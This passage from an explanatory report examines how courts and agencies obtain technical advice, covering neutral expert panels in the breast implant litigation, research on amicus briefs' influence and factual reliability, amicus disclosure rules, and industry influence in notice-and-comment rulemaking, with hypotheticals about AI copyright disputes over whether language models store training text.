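In Oregon, Jones first held a "science day", a tutorial that the plaintiffs had asked for. The manufacturers then filed 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. Jones appointed a medical school professor as special master to find neutral advisers in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and toxicology. Only the first three fields had an adviser by the time of the hearing. A biochemist joined afterwards.

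Jones wanted advice rather than testimony, so the original plan did not give the parties the safeguards of Rule 706. After a motion from the plaintiffs, Jones agreed to give the advisers written instructions, communicate with them on the record and let the lawyers question them about their reports. Both sides proposed questions for the instructions. In the final version, Jones asked the advisers whether each expert's opinion rested on sound methods and reliable data, and whether these supported the conclusion. Jones also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if studies of disease rates were missing or inconclusive, and whether the data applied to the disease in these lawsuits, because the plaintiffs claimed to have an atypical disease and the available studies might cover typical ones.

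The advisers wrote separate reports. The immunologist, the rheumatologist and the biochemist found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted reasoning and methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

Hooper and colleagues report that both panels' findings were consistent with those of independent scientific panels that later examined related issues. This is some evidence that the findings were accurate, which research on expert advice rarely provides. But it comes from only two panels on one subject, and the later panels probably relied on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement based on new data would have been.

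The result from a single panel also depends a good deal on chance. Sanders and Kaye (1997), in *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants*, approved of Jones's approach but pointed out that another court, hearing different experts, could reach a different result. They expected the national panel's conclusions to apply more widely.

The national panel also cost less per lawsuit, at about $75 compared with nearly $1,100 in Oregon. Pooling the expertise made sense because every case raised the same question about the same kind of product. Even so, Hooper and colleagues advise judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases, given the cost, the time and the difficulty of finding suitable people willing to serve.

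Jones's questions would need little change for a dispute over an AI program's output. If a company offers an AI analysis as evidence that a rival copied its code, a technical adviser could say whether the program's published tests used a sound method and whether their results apply to this code. A high score on open-source code might show little about the program's accuracy on private software written in an unusual style, just as studies of typical diseases might show little about an atypical one. Advice within four months would be workable, but three years would be too long for most questions about a current AI system.

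Courts could find it harder to recruit neutral advisers for AI cases than for the breast implant cases. Hooper and colleagues warn that scientists and lawyers seem to define conflicts of interest differently, and they recommend a written questionnaire that spells out the court's standard. For AI, the questionnaire would have to cover past jobs at AI companies, shares in them, research grants and free access to their models. A judge who ruled out everyone with any such tie might have few people left who know how the newest systems work.

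## Uninvited amicus briefs: their influence and their facts

A court that can't find or pay for a neutral adviser may still receive plenty of technical advice. Anyone can send the Supreme Court an amicus brief if a lawyer admitted to practise there will file it. Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*, an online tally, counts 15,481 briefs in cases docketed in the 2017 to 2025 terms. Just over half arrived after the Court had agreed to hear the case, and the rest arrived while it was deciding whether to do so.

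*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) reports that about 10% of the Supreme Court's cases drew an amicus brief in the early twentieth century, compared with 85% by the 1990s. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) reports that the share had reached 98% by the 2014–15 term, with nearly 800 briefs. Cases docketed in the 2024 term drew 1,041 briefs after the Court agreed to hear them, an average of about 17 per case with at least one brief.

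Supreme Court Report lists 6,700 amicus filers, not counting the federal government. Three-quarters of them appear only once, and these one-time filers together led about a third of the briefs. At the other extreme, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, led 320, and the US Chamber of Commerce led 263.

### Who recruits the volunteers

Many of these volunteers file because a lawyer asked them to. Larsen and Devins spoke to dozens of leading Supreme Court lawyers and described two jobs that had developed around the briefs. An "amicus wrangler" recruits people and groups whose support would help one side, often pairing each with an experienced Supreme Court lawyer. An "amicus whisperer" coordinates what the recruits say.

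In *King v. Burwell*, a 2015 case about the Affordable Care Act, the federal government broke with its usual practice and had a private lawyer recruit and coordinate briefs for its side. Chief Justice John Roberts cited two of them in the Court's opinion and appears to have relied heavily on one by a group of economists.

The Court didn't invite those economists, but one side's lawyers helped recruit them. Such recruitment reduces the obstacles that keep many academics from commenting on a proposed rule, because a law firm can explain why the case matters and do much of the writing. It can bring in very knowledgeable people who would never have filed unprompted, but the firm will call the ones who agree with its client.

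Larsen and Devins defend the system. They argue, among other things, that lawyers who appear before the Court repeatedly have reputations to protect, so more people have a reason to police unreliable claims. They accept that the system is clubby and that those who can afford the best lawyers may get more of the justices' attention.

The argument that lawyers keep their briefs accurate to protect their reputations is stronger for claims about law than for claims about technology. A clerk can quickly check how a brief describes a precedent by looking up the case, but may have no way to check a claim about how often an AI model reproduces its training data. If that claim is wrong, the lawyer's reputation may never suffer.

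### Briefs and outcomes

Kearney and Merrill built a database of all 6,141 cases that the Supreme Court heard and decided in the 1946 to 1995 terms. In cases without amicus briefs, the petitioner (the party asking the Court to overturn the decision below) won 60% of the time. When amicus briefs supported the petitioner, the petitioner's win rate was less than one percentage point higher. When they supported the respondent, the other party, it was under 53%, more than seven points below the rate without briefs.

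Kearney and Merrill suggest that respondents more often have lawyers who are new to the Supreme Court, and so gain more from outside help. Supporters may also be better at spotting the respondents who would have won anyway.

They also tested a complaint by Justice Antonin Scalia. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Court let psychotherapists keep what patients tell them out of federal court proceedings. Fourteen amicus briefs supported this privilege, most of them from professional associations of therapists and social workers, and none opposed it. Scalia, dissenting, said this was no surprise, because no interest group is devoted to finding the truth in federal cases. If the justices follow the weight of organised opinion, a side with a larger lead in briefs should win more often.

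*Jaffee* was the only case in fifty years with at least fourteen briefs on one side and none on the other, so Kearney and Merrill looked at cases where one side had a smaller lead in briefs.

| Briefs for one side, with none for the other | Change in petitioners' win rate when the briefs supported the petitioner | Change when they supported the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| One | +7 points (545 cases) | −4 points (400 cases) |
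| Two | +11 points (165 cases) | −10 points (146 cases) |
| Three or more | −1 point (121 cases) | −4 points (112 cases) |

Sides with one or two more amicus briefs than their opponents won more often, while a larger lead made little difference. Kearney and Merrill read this as evidence against the idea that justices count supporters. The bottom row is weak evidence, though, because chance alone could easily move the win rate by eight or nine percentage points in a group of 121 cases.

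Some of the pattern comes from the Solicitor General, whose briefs had a very high success rate. When Kearney and Merrill left out cases in which the Solicitor General filed an amicus brief, the win rate moved close to the 60% benchmark in four of the six groups. They cautiously concluded that a small lead may help but a large one doesn't. They also found that the briefs the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those they didn't cite.

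Even a higher win rate would not prove influence, because groups choose which cases to file in. When deciding which cases to hear, for example, the Court granted 13.8% of the paid petitions that had amicus support from someone other than the federal government, compared with 2.1% of those without. Supreme Court Report warns beside these figures, "This is not an effect." Groups file in cases that already seem likely to interest the Court, and the reasons that make a case worth the price of a brief often make it worth hearing too.

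Later researchers studied how briefs might influence justices. Paul Collins (2004) argued that they persuade by supplying information. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) put more weight on the filer's status, measured by how well connected a group was to others that signed the same briefs. A prominent group didn't always help its own side. The more conservative justices were less likely to cast a liberal vote when a powerful liberal group supported a liberal outcome.

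A study of 9,851 votes in the 1991 to 2002 terms classed interest groups as liberal or conservative by their general aims, then separated briefs supporting a group's usual side from briefs supporting the other side. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), for example, the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed letting police stop and frisk someone because of an anonymous tip about a gun.

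Amicus briefs supporting a group's usual side had no measurable link with the justices' votes on average. But when a net five groups argued unexpectedly for the liberal outcome, the estimated chance of a liberal vote rose from 45% to 55%. Unexpected support is plausibly more believable because bias can't easily explain it. However, whatever was unusual enough about a case to draw that support may also have moved the justices, whether or not anyone filed. The authors reply that groups and justices weren't simply reacting to the same facts, because much amicus activity had no link with votes. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

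Most briefs on technical questions take the expected side. A publishers' association will say that AI models copy books, and a developer will deny it. A court would learn more from a brief in which developer-funded researchers conceded that the models sometimes reproduce whole pages.

### Briefs and the wording of opinions

A brief can also affect what an opinion says, which matters more to later cases than who won. Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, compared 2,016 amicus briefs with the 229 majority opinions in the same cases, from the 2002 to 2004 terms. They used software built to catch student plagiarism, which looked for shared runs of at least six words and allowed for light editing.

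On average, an amicus brief shared wording with 2.7% of the majority opinion, or roughly 300 words. Earlier work using the same method found 9.8% for the parties' briefs and 4.3% for lower federal court opinions. About a fifth of the amicus briefs shared no wording with the opinion. The justices seldom borrowed a phrase to attack it. In a sample of 60 briefs, they did so with only 7 of 1,032 matched phrases.

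Collins and colleagues then estimated which features of a brief were associated with more shared wording. For features that vary by degree, the table gives the change in shared wording associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the feature.

| Feature of the brief | Change in shared wording |
|---|---|
| The Solicitor General filed it | +135% |
| It repeats more of the supported party's brief | +30% |
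| One of nine organisations that clerks said they read with extra care filed it | +24% |
| A state government filed it | +13% |
| Its reasoning is clearer, as scored from its vocabulary | +13% |
| It repeats more of the lower courts' opinions | +9% |
| Its sentences are shorter | +6% |
| It repeats more of the other briefs on its side | +5% |

Other things equal, the Solicitor General's briefs (first row) shared wording with about 4.3% of an opinion, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary brief. Some of the shared wording is open quotation. For example, the opinion in *Clackamas Gastroenterology v. Wells* (2003) set out, with attribution, the government's test for when a doctor who part-owns a practice counts as its employee.

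The finding on repetition is harder to interpret. Briefs that repeated what the parties had said shared more wording with the Court's opinions, even though the Court's own rule discourages such repetition. Collins and colleagues point to psychological research in which people found a statement more believable after hearing it several times. *The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs on Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Hazelton, Hinkle and Spriggs, 2019) found a similar pattern in more than 12,000 party and amicus briefs from 1988 to 2005. Information that appeared across many briefs and lower court opinions was more likely to appear in the majority opinion.

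A match between an amicus brief and an opinion may have a more ordinary explanation. If an amicus copies a sentence from a party's brief and a justice takes the same sentence from the party's brief, the software still counts a match with the amicus brief. Central arguments also tend to appear in many briefs, and an opinion has to deal with them whoever raised them. Collins and colleagues included repetition in their model partly to address this, but they acknowledge that the software can't show how much of an opinion came only from the amici. It is also impossible to know what the opinion would have said without them.

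The method can also understate a brief's influence, because it misses ideas that a justice takes from the brief and rewords, as a careful writer would with a technical explanation.

If repetition persuades courts, lawyers who coordinate amicus briefs can use it. Ten briefs that make the same claim about an AI system may look like ten experts agreeing independently, even if one law firm suggested the claim to all of them. In that case, the briefs' errors would be highly correlated, and the tenth brief would add almost nothing to what the court knows.

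### Facts from briefs

Some judges value amicus briefs mainly for their facts. Justice Stephen Breyer said in 1998 that briefs on technical matters help to make judges "not experts but educated lay persons", as Kearney and Merrill record. Amicus briefs are also the Supreme Court's main source of social science, but the facts in them usually reach the Court untested.

Larsen and Devins acknowledge that some of these facts are wrong, citing Larsen's earlier article, *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014). Larsen examined factual claims that the justices took from amicus briefs between 2008 and 2013, and found that the justices often cited only the brief as authority, not its underlying source. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), a copyright case, the Court relied on a library association's brief for the claim that American libraries hold at least 200 million books published abroad.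 The brief had taken the figure from a blog post. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), a case about background checks on government contractors, the Court cited an industry brief for the claim that more than 88% of US companies check their workers' backgrounds. The brief gave no source for the figure.

Either figure could still be right. Poor sourcing makes both hard to check, and only a better count of books or companies would show whether they are accurate.

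The usual reply, that the other side will expose a bad claim, assumes that someone files a brief for the other side. In Kearney and Merrill's data, about 44% of the cases with any amicus briefs had them for only one party. This is probably less common now that a typical case draws so many briefs, but there may still be no opposing brief that addresses the same technical point. The Supreme Court also accepts no reply briefs from amici, so a computer scientist who supports the petitioner can't answer a claim that first appears a month later in a brief for the respondent. The petitioner's lawyers can answer it if they understand it and have room in their own reply brief.

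Clerks also screen the briefs. They read them first and pass on the ones that seem useful, and former clerks have said that they skimmed most of them. A survey of clerks who served between 1966 and 2001 identified nine organisations whose briefs get extra care, and Collins and colleagues used this list in their analysis. It includes the Chamber of Commerce, the AFL-CIO union federation and several civil rights groups, but no scientific or engineering body. These organisations have earned trust as legal advocates, so a clerk who relies on the same cues in an AI case may pass over the brief with the best measurements.

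Aaron-Andrew Bruhl and Adam Feldman have proposed giving clerks software that compares the texts of briefs and picks out those with something new in them. This would help a lone engineer whose brief might otherwise go unread among many near-copies. It would not show whether the engineer was right, because the software would flag an invented statistic as new just as it would a real one.

### Two briefs about one model

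Copyright cases about AI test all these checks by raising the technical question of whether a trained model stores copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's model did not store copies of its training pictures. A week later, a regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that language models did contain copies of song lyrics. The models, the evidence and the law all differed, so both courts could have been right about the technology.

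In a hypothetical US appeal, amicus briefs might address whether a language model contains copies of its training text. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody can open the file and read a page of a novel in it. Yet if someone types the start of a passage, the model will sometimes continue it word for word, especially if the passage appeared many times in the training data.

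Suppose one group of computer scientists files a brief supporting the developer. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 passages chosen at random from its training data, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 20 cases, or 0.2%. They conclude that the model has learned patterns of language and doesn't store books. A second group files a brief supporting the authors. They tried 100 famous passages, got back 40, and conclude that the model is a compressed library.

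Both results could be accurate, because the groups tested different passages. They may also have used openings of different lengths, allowed different numbers of attempts, or disagreed about how many matching words make a copy. A judge who notices this learns from the two briefs together that famous passages are often reproduced and most others aren't. Otherwise, the judge may think that somebody is lying, or settle on a figure in between that is accurate for neither set of passages.

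US copyright law defines a copy broadly, as an object from which a work can be reproduced, directly or with the help of a machine. The court would therefore want to know whether people can get these particular authors' books out of the model, and how much effort it takes. Neither group tested that. A judge could ask a court-appointed expert to run such a test, but amici decide for themselves what to test.

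The experts also have unequal access. If the developer keeps the model and its training data private, only experts working with the developer can draw a random sample. The authors' experts have to use the public product, which may block long quotations before the user sees them. A low rate of copying in their tests could then be due to the filter, which would make it weak evidence of what the weights contain.

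The research on wording suggests that if the Solicitor General filed a brief, its description of the model would be the most likely to appear in the court's opinion, followed by descriptions that echo a party's own brief. Neither the Solicitor General's authorship nor similarity to a party's brief would make a description more accurate. The famous passages and the random ones are evidence on different questions, and a court could easily adopt the clearer brief's metaphor without working out which question it addressed.

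### Who paid for the brief

The judge might also want to know who paid the experts. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29 requires an amicus to name anyone who gave money intended to fund the brief, but exempts the amicus's own members and lawyers. A company can join an association and pay for its brief as a member without being named.

The committee responsible for the rule tried to narrow this gap. Its proposal would have exempted members from being named only if they had belonged for at least a year, as Eid (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*. An AI company that joined an association in March and gave it $50,000 for a brief in May would have had to be named, because it was a new member and its contribution was above the $100 threshold.

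The proposal had reached the Supreme Court when senior members of the Judicial Conference raised concerns about privacy. Since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court has recognised that forcing groups to reveal their members can scare people away from joining. The committee withdrew the package in March 2026, and in April it voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement for new members. Eid reports that the committee weighed the strength of the opposition and the lack of clear evidence of how often anyone used the loophole.

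Other parts of the proposal had failed earlier. The proposed changes drew more than 400 comment letters, according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025), and lawyers for plaintiffs and for defendants both opposed requiring the court's permission to file. In April 2025 the committee also voted against making an amicus disclose that a party or its lawyers had supplied a quarter or more of the amicus's annual revenue, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*.

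The supervising Standing Committee unanimously approved the reduced version on June 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The proposal then went to the Judicial Conference. An amicus would have to say whether a party wrote any of the brief, helped pay for it, or holds majority control of the organisation that filed it. A group less than a year old would have to say when it was created. The new text is slightly looser than the current rule on outside donors, because an amicus would not have to disclose their contributions of $100 or less.

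Even the stricter version would not have covered the most common ties between AI researchers and AI companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants, or on free access to its models, could sign a brief supporting that developer without disclosing either, because neither was meant to pay for the brief. A court can ask an expert it appoints about such ties in a questionnaire before the work begins, but a volunteer can file a brief without answering one.

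## Who writes comments on proposed rules, and who is heeded

A federal agency that ignores a serious comment on a proposed rule risks having the rule overturned in court, whereas a court can ignore an amicus brief. The legal force of comments mostly benefits people who can write at length about technical details. Many of them were also talking to the agency long before it published the proposal.

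### Before the proposal

If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court may decide that the public never had a chance to comment on it, and the agency has to take comments again. Agencies therefore do much of their negotiating early and try to have a nearly finished rule before they ask for comments. They generally don't have to keep a public record of the meetings and calls before then.

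Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, traced this stage in 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from large industrial plants. For each industry, such as coke ovens or boat building, EPA had to find out how little the cleanest plants emitted and set a limit for the rest based on that. Wagner and colleagues chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting cruder kinds of capture, such as gifts and promises of jobs, so any tilt towards industry would more likely come from the process than from the staff.

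| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts before the proposal, average per rule | About 170 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule, total | 9, plus 7 joint filings | 4, plus 7 joint filings |

About half of industry's early contacts came from EPA's formal requests for information, because the agency had to ask companies how their factories worked. The other half, 84 per rule on average, were informal meetings, calls and letters. Companies had a further advantage because the request letters, which public interest groups did not receive, alerted them that a rule was coming.

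Some companies did more than answer questions. One corporate official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about spending nine months turning the company's practices into a 300-page draft regulation with supporting data. The company gave the draft to EPA before the agency had really started work, and the official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

An agency writing rules on AI would be in a position similar to EPA's, because developers hold much of the evidence. But EPA could require factories to answer its questions. An agency without that power would see only what developers chose to send.

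Environmental groups were also active, but mostly on the timing of rules. EPA issued 73% of the air toxics rules under court orders enforcing deadlines that Congress had set, and Wagner and colleagues expect that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those orders. Winning the lawsuits may have reduced the groups' influence on the content of the rules, because an agency in a hurry depends more on whoever already has the data.

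Banks had similar access after the 2008 financial crisis. Kimberly Krawiec studied the making of the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, and found that banks and their associations accounted for 93% of the meetings with agency officials. They also sent carefully researched comments, while people writing for the public mostly sent short, general ones that insulted the banks. The law professor Richard Pierce recounts the study in *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review.

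### The duty to answer

After an agency publishes a proposed rule, it must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court treated the duty to answer as a requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act itself.

A 1977 case, *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products*, shows what can happen when an agency doesn't answer a comment. The Food and Drug Administration had set minimum temperatures for smoking fish, to prevent botulism. Fish processors commented that so much heat would make whitefish unsaleable. The agency never addressed this objection, and an appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

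Courts protect some kinds of comments more than others. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) sorts arguments into three kinds: technical claims, claims about how to balance competing interests, and accounts of what a policy would mean for a particular community. Judges generally fault agencies only for failing to answer the first two. If a resident writes that fumes from a plant keep the children indoors on windy days, and the plant's engineer writes that the required monitor stops working above a certain temperature, a court is much more likely to fault the agency for not answering the engineer.

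Commenting also preserves objections for later lawsuits. Someone who didn't raise an objection in enough detail during the comment period generally can't raise it in court, so a company's lawyers have good reason to include every objection they might want to use. In an earlier study of five energy and environmental proposals, Holm and Goodwin found that organised interests sent massive comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

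These incentives can lead to information capture, which is control through the volume and complexity of information. In Wagner's account, nothing in the process filters submissions. A company may spend little to add another fifty pages, but the agency must read them, decide which points are significant and answer those. Any group that wants to contest the company's claims has to read them too. Groups with less money drop out, leaving the agency to deal mainly with the side that can afford to continue. This can happen without the company bribing or misleading anyone.

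Some companies may do this on purpose. Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam described the tactics in a 1978 book on the strategic use of regulation. A company that has to hand over a damaging fact can bury it in irrelevant material. It can also supply the fact, dispute its reliability and start a new study to get better data.

### What comments change

The best-known evidence of business influence is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with business's share of the comments. According to Wagner and colleagues, that share was 57% overall, compared with 6% for public interest groups.

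Industry's share was even larger in the EPA air toxics rules, where it sent an average of 81% of the comments on a rule. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. EPA discussed about 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on about 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

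These figures on changes are less certain than the counts of comments. EPA generally didn't name the industry commenters behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for the changes that weakened the rule. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and the students who coded EPA's explanations often disagreed; on one measure, the reliability score was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rules that drew more industry comments had more weakening changes, but so did rules that drew more comments from public interest groups, because the two kinds of comments rose together.

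Earlier research found much less business influence. Marissa Martino Golden (1998) studied a small set of rules and found that agencies mostly resisted major changes. When they did change something, they tended to side with the proposal's supporters over its critics.

Most of the rules Yackee and Yackee studied attracted little public attention, so their study doesn't show whether agencies treat comments differently when more people are watching. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* covers 12 rules from seven agencies, each rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them.

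| Type of comment | How often the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 54% |
| Asked for a substantive change | 38% |
| Made an economic argument | 29% |
| Made a legal argument | 14% |

The agencies rejected 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones, a much smaller gap than in the air toxics rules. It made no difference whether several commenters raised an issue or only one did. But counting the requests that agencies agreed to may overstate what commenters achieved because, as Shapiro points out, an agency can propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it can later appear to give way.

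The low success rate for legal arguments may not last. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's interpretation of the statutes it administers. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025) recounts that some observers saw the change as a blow to federal rulemaking. An agency can no longer count on a court to accept its reading of an ambiguous law, so it has more reason to take a competing reading seriously.

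Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and distinguishes between answering a comment and changing a rule in response. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted. If so, counting how often final rules mention industry will exaggerate its influence, because agencies make many of those mentions to meet their duty to answer comments.

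Even when an agency changes the text of a proposed rule, the change may have nothing to do with comments. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, tracked individual commands, such as a requirement to file a report, instead of whole documents. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, built on this approach to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rules with the obligations they addressed. They could analyse 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the rules, and their software matched comments to only 684 of them (5.6%). Most of the obligations that EPA revised had no matched comments.

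EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Much of that gap may reflect differences between rules, since a controversial rule attracts more comments and may change more anyway. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the association was weaker and could have been due to chance. Opposition did not seem to matter either. EPA revised 62% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could also be due to chance.

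Fan and Yao also looked at how EPA changed the most heavily discussed obligations. Organisations were most of the commenters on 87% of the obligations that EPA only reworded, but on 57% of those where it changed what companies had to do. These figures don't suggest that organisations got what they wanted. However, Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether it came from an organisation. Under a stricter method, only four of the obligations had mostly organisational commenters, too few to compare.

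A bigger problem is that the study's sample was limited to comments that could be read, and only about 2% of those came from attachments. More than half of all comments to EPA consist only of an attachment, and many organisations submit theirs that way. The sample therefore probably contains few of the long technical filings that should matter most under EPA's duty to answer comments. The study is better evidence that EPA often revises rules for its own reasons than that industry's comments have little effect.

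### Better information or the threat of a lawsuit

Industry can win a change to a proposed rule because its objection is correct. Suppose EPA proposes requiring a monitor that can't survive the heat of a furnace, a company demonstrates the problem, and EPA drops the requirement. A researcher coding the outcome would record that the rule was weakened at industry's request, even though the requirement could never have worked. Such cases are one reason Carpenter warns that a match between a rule and industry's wishes doesn't prove capture. Researchers would also need evidence that industry's pressure, rather than the merits of its argument, produced the change.

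Regulators say they value data, as did the 115 former EPA regulators in the survey by Topazian and colleagues (2024) that Tran and colleagues cite. EPA advises commenters on its website that simple support or opposition counts as general feedback, but information that backs up an argument is more likely to inform a decision. An agency official quoted in *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) called comments without supporting data "just not that useful".

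Former regulators are unlikely to say in a survey that they gave in to threats, though, and fear of a lawsuit would also produce a preference for data, because a court is most likely to take a technical objection seriously when good evidence supports it. One lawyer quoted by Wagner and colleagues gave both explanations, saying that EPA listens to technical criticism because it wants to appear reasonable and because fixing a rule's flaws helps the rule survive in court.

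In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The study is a partial test of whether agencies respond to the information in a comment or to the power of the person who wrote it. The agency was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members, but it responded more to better comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited a comment. Under Love's distinction between an answer and a change, a citation shows that the agency answered the comment, but not that it changed the rule in response.

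Patrick Schmidt's case study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration found that formal comments were the most influential form of input because they created an immediate risk of litigation. Fan and Yao report that Brian Libgober and Steven Rashin read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found few threats to involve the courts or Congress. But a company's detailed objection makes a lawsuit possible even if it doesn't mention one, and the agency's lawyers will understand that.

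A company can also gain from a lawsuit it expects to lose. Court challenges delayed workplace safety standards by about two years on average, according to a 1991 article by the law professors Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity. In one of their examples, postponing compliance costs for that long saved an industry $320,000. An agency that wants protections in place soon may prefer to compromise.

The compromise can happen after the comment period, without most of the commenters. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups had commented on an EPA rule about wood preserving, but only three groups went to court over it. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some of their points during the comment period and did not join the litigation, which undercut those gains. Wagner and colleagues found that about 70% of the air toxics rules changed at least once after they were final,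 but couldn't tell how many of those revisions came from negotiations with companies.

Interest groups can also try to influence rules by lobbying the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Business groups may have had better arguments, or they may have chosen rules that were likely to change anyway. But agencies' duty to answer public comments does not easily explain the result, because the lobbying happens outside the comment process.

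Politics also affects which comments agencies heed. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Susan Yackee (2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence. This suggests that agencies respond to more than the quality of the information they receive.

Technical comments are not always well founded. Opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research that had not passed peer review or came from authors with conflicts of interest, according to work by Natalie Hemmerich and colleagues that Tran and colleagues cite. An agency may take such a comment seriously because it could lose the rule if it answers badly.

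Most plausibly, information and legal pressure together influence agencies. Agencies need data to write a workable rule and to defend it, and regulated companies have much of that data and the means to sue. To separate the two influences, a researcher could compare equally well-supported technical comments from people who could afford to go to court and people who couldn't. If agencies adopted the first group's suggestions more often, the legal threat would be part of the reason.

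### Finding the people who don't write

Pierce blames the courts' role for both delay and bias, and wants supporters of effective regulation to reconsider that role. Among other precedents, he cites a steamboat safety commission that cut boiler explosions by over 80% in the 1850s without mandatory comment procedures or court review. Removing agencies' duty to answer comments would give commenters less reason to pad them, but it would also let an agency ignore a university researcher as easily as a trade association.

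Some recent rules have skipped the comment stage. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reviewed rules that six federal agencies issued between January and July 2025 and reported that agencies had bypassed public notice, in some cases by going straight to a final rule. People with useful data on those rules had no formal opportunity to submit it before the rules became final.

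A less drastic remedy is to keep comments open to everyone and add targeted outreach, in which the agency contacts people who know or care about a subject but are unlikely to comment unprompted. In 2018, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies plan their public engagement, consider starting it before they publish a proposal, and reach out directly to groups that would otherwise not take part. According to Holm and Goodwin, a report written for the Conference had found that sophisticated participants flood the comment process while individual members of the public stay out of it.

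Early outreach could bring in the academic from the earlier example, who knows hiring software well but has too little at stake to comment. An official drafting a rule could call five such researchers and ask whether a proposed accuracy test would catch the failures they have seen. The agency could then use their answers to redesign the test before proposing the rule. If they waited for the comment period, the agency might have to publish a new proposal before it could adopt a substantially different test.

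Agencies could also help small organisations work together. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisations were especially likely to change a rule, according to an interview published by the Niskanen Center. A coalition of engineers, employers and job applicants might therefore influence an agency when a single professor doesn't, although such a coalition may also form more easily around requests that an agency would readily accept.

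In many other developed countries, officials mainly consult stakeholders they choose and don't usually invite everyone to comment on a complete draft, as a speaker notes in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*. American agencies can do both, which lets outsiders challenge what the invited experts said, but only if the agency puts the experts' advice in the docket, including advice it received before the proposal.

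Agency outreach has had little protection from changes of government. In April 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to seek input from affected communities and make it easier for people to petition for new rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have agencies issue a participation plan with each proposed rule and, with the final rule, an account of how public engagement affected it. Agencies would plan to seek different kinds of expertise at different stages, and judges could use both documents when reviewing the rule. A president could adopt much of this without a new law, but a later president could presumably undo it the same way.

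Outreach also brings back the weakness of invited input, because officials will tend to call people they already know. It gives those people influence mainly at the start. A researcher who helped design a test before the proposal is unlikely to be involved two years later, when lawyers for the agency and a company settle a lawsuit over the final rule.

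## Mass, fake and machine-written comments

The rules that attract the most attention receive more comments than officials can easily read. EPA's 2014 proposal on which waters the Clean Water Act protects drew more than a million, and about 90% of them were identical letters that interest groups had organised.

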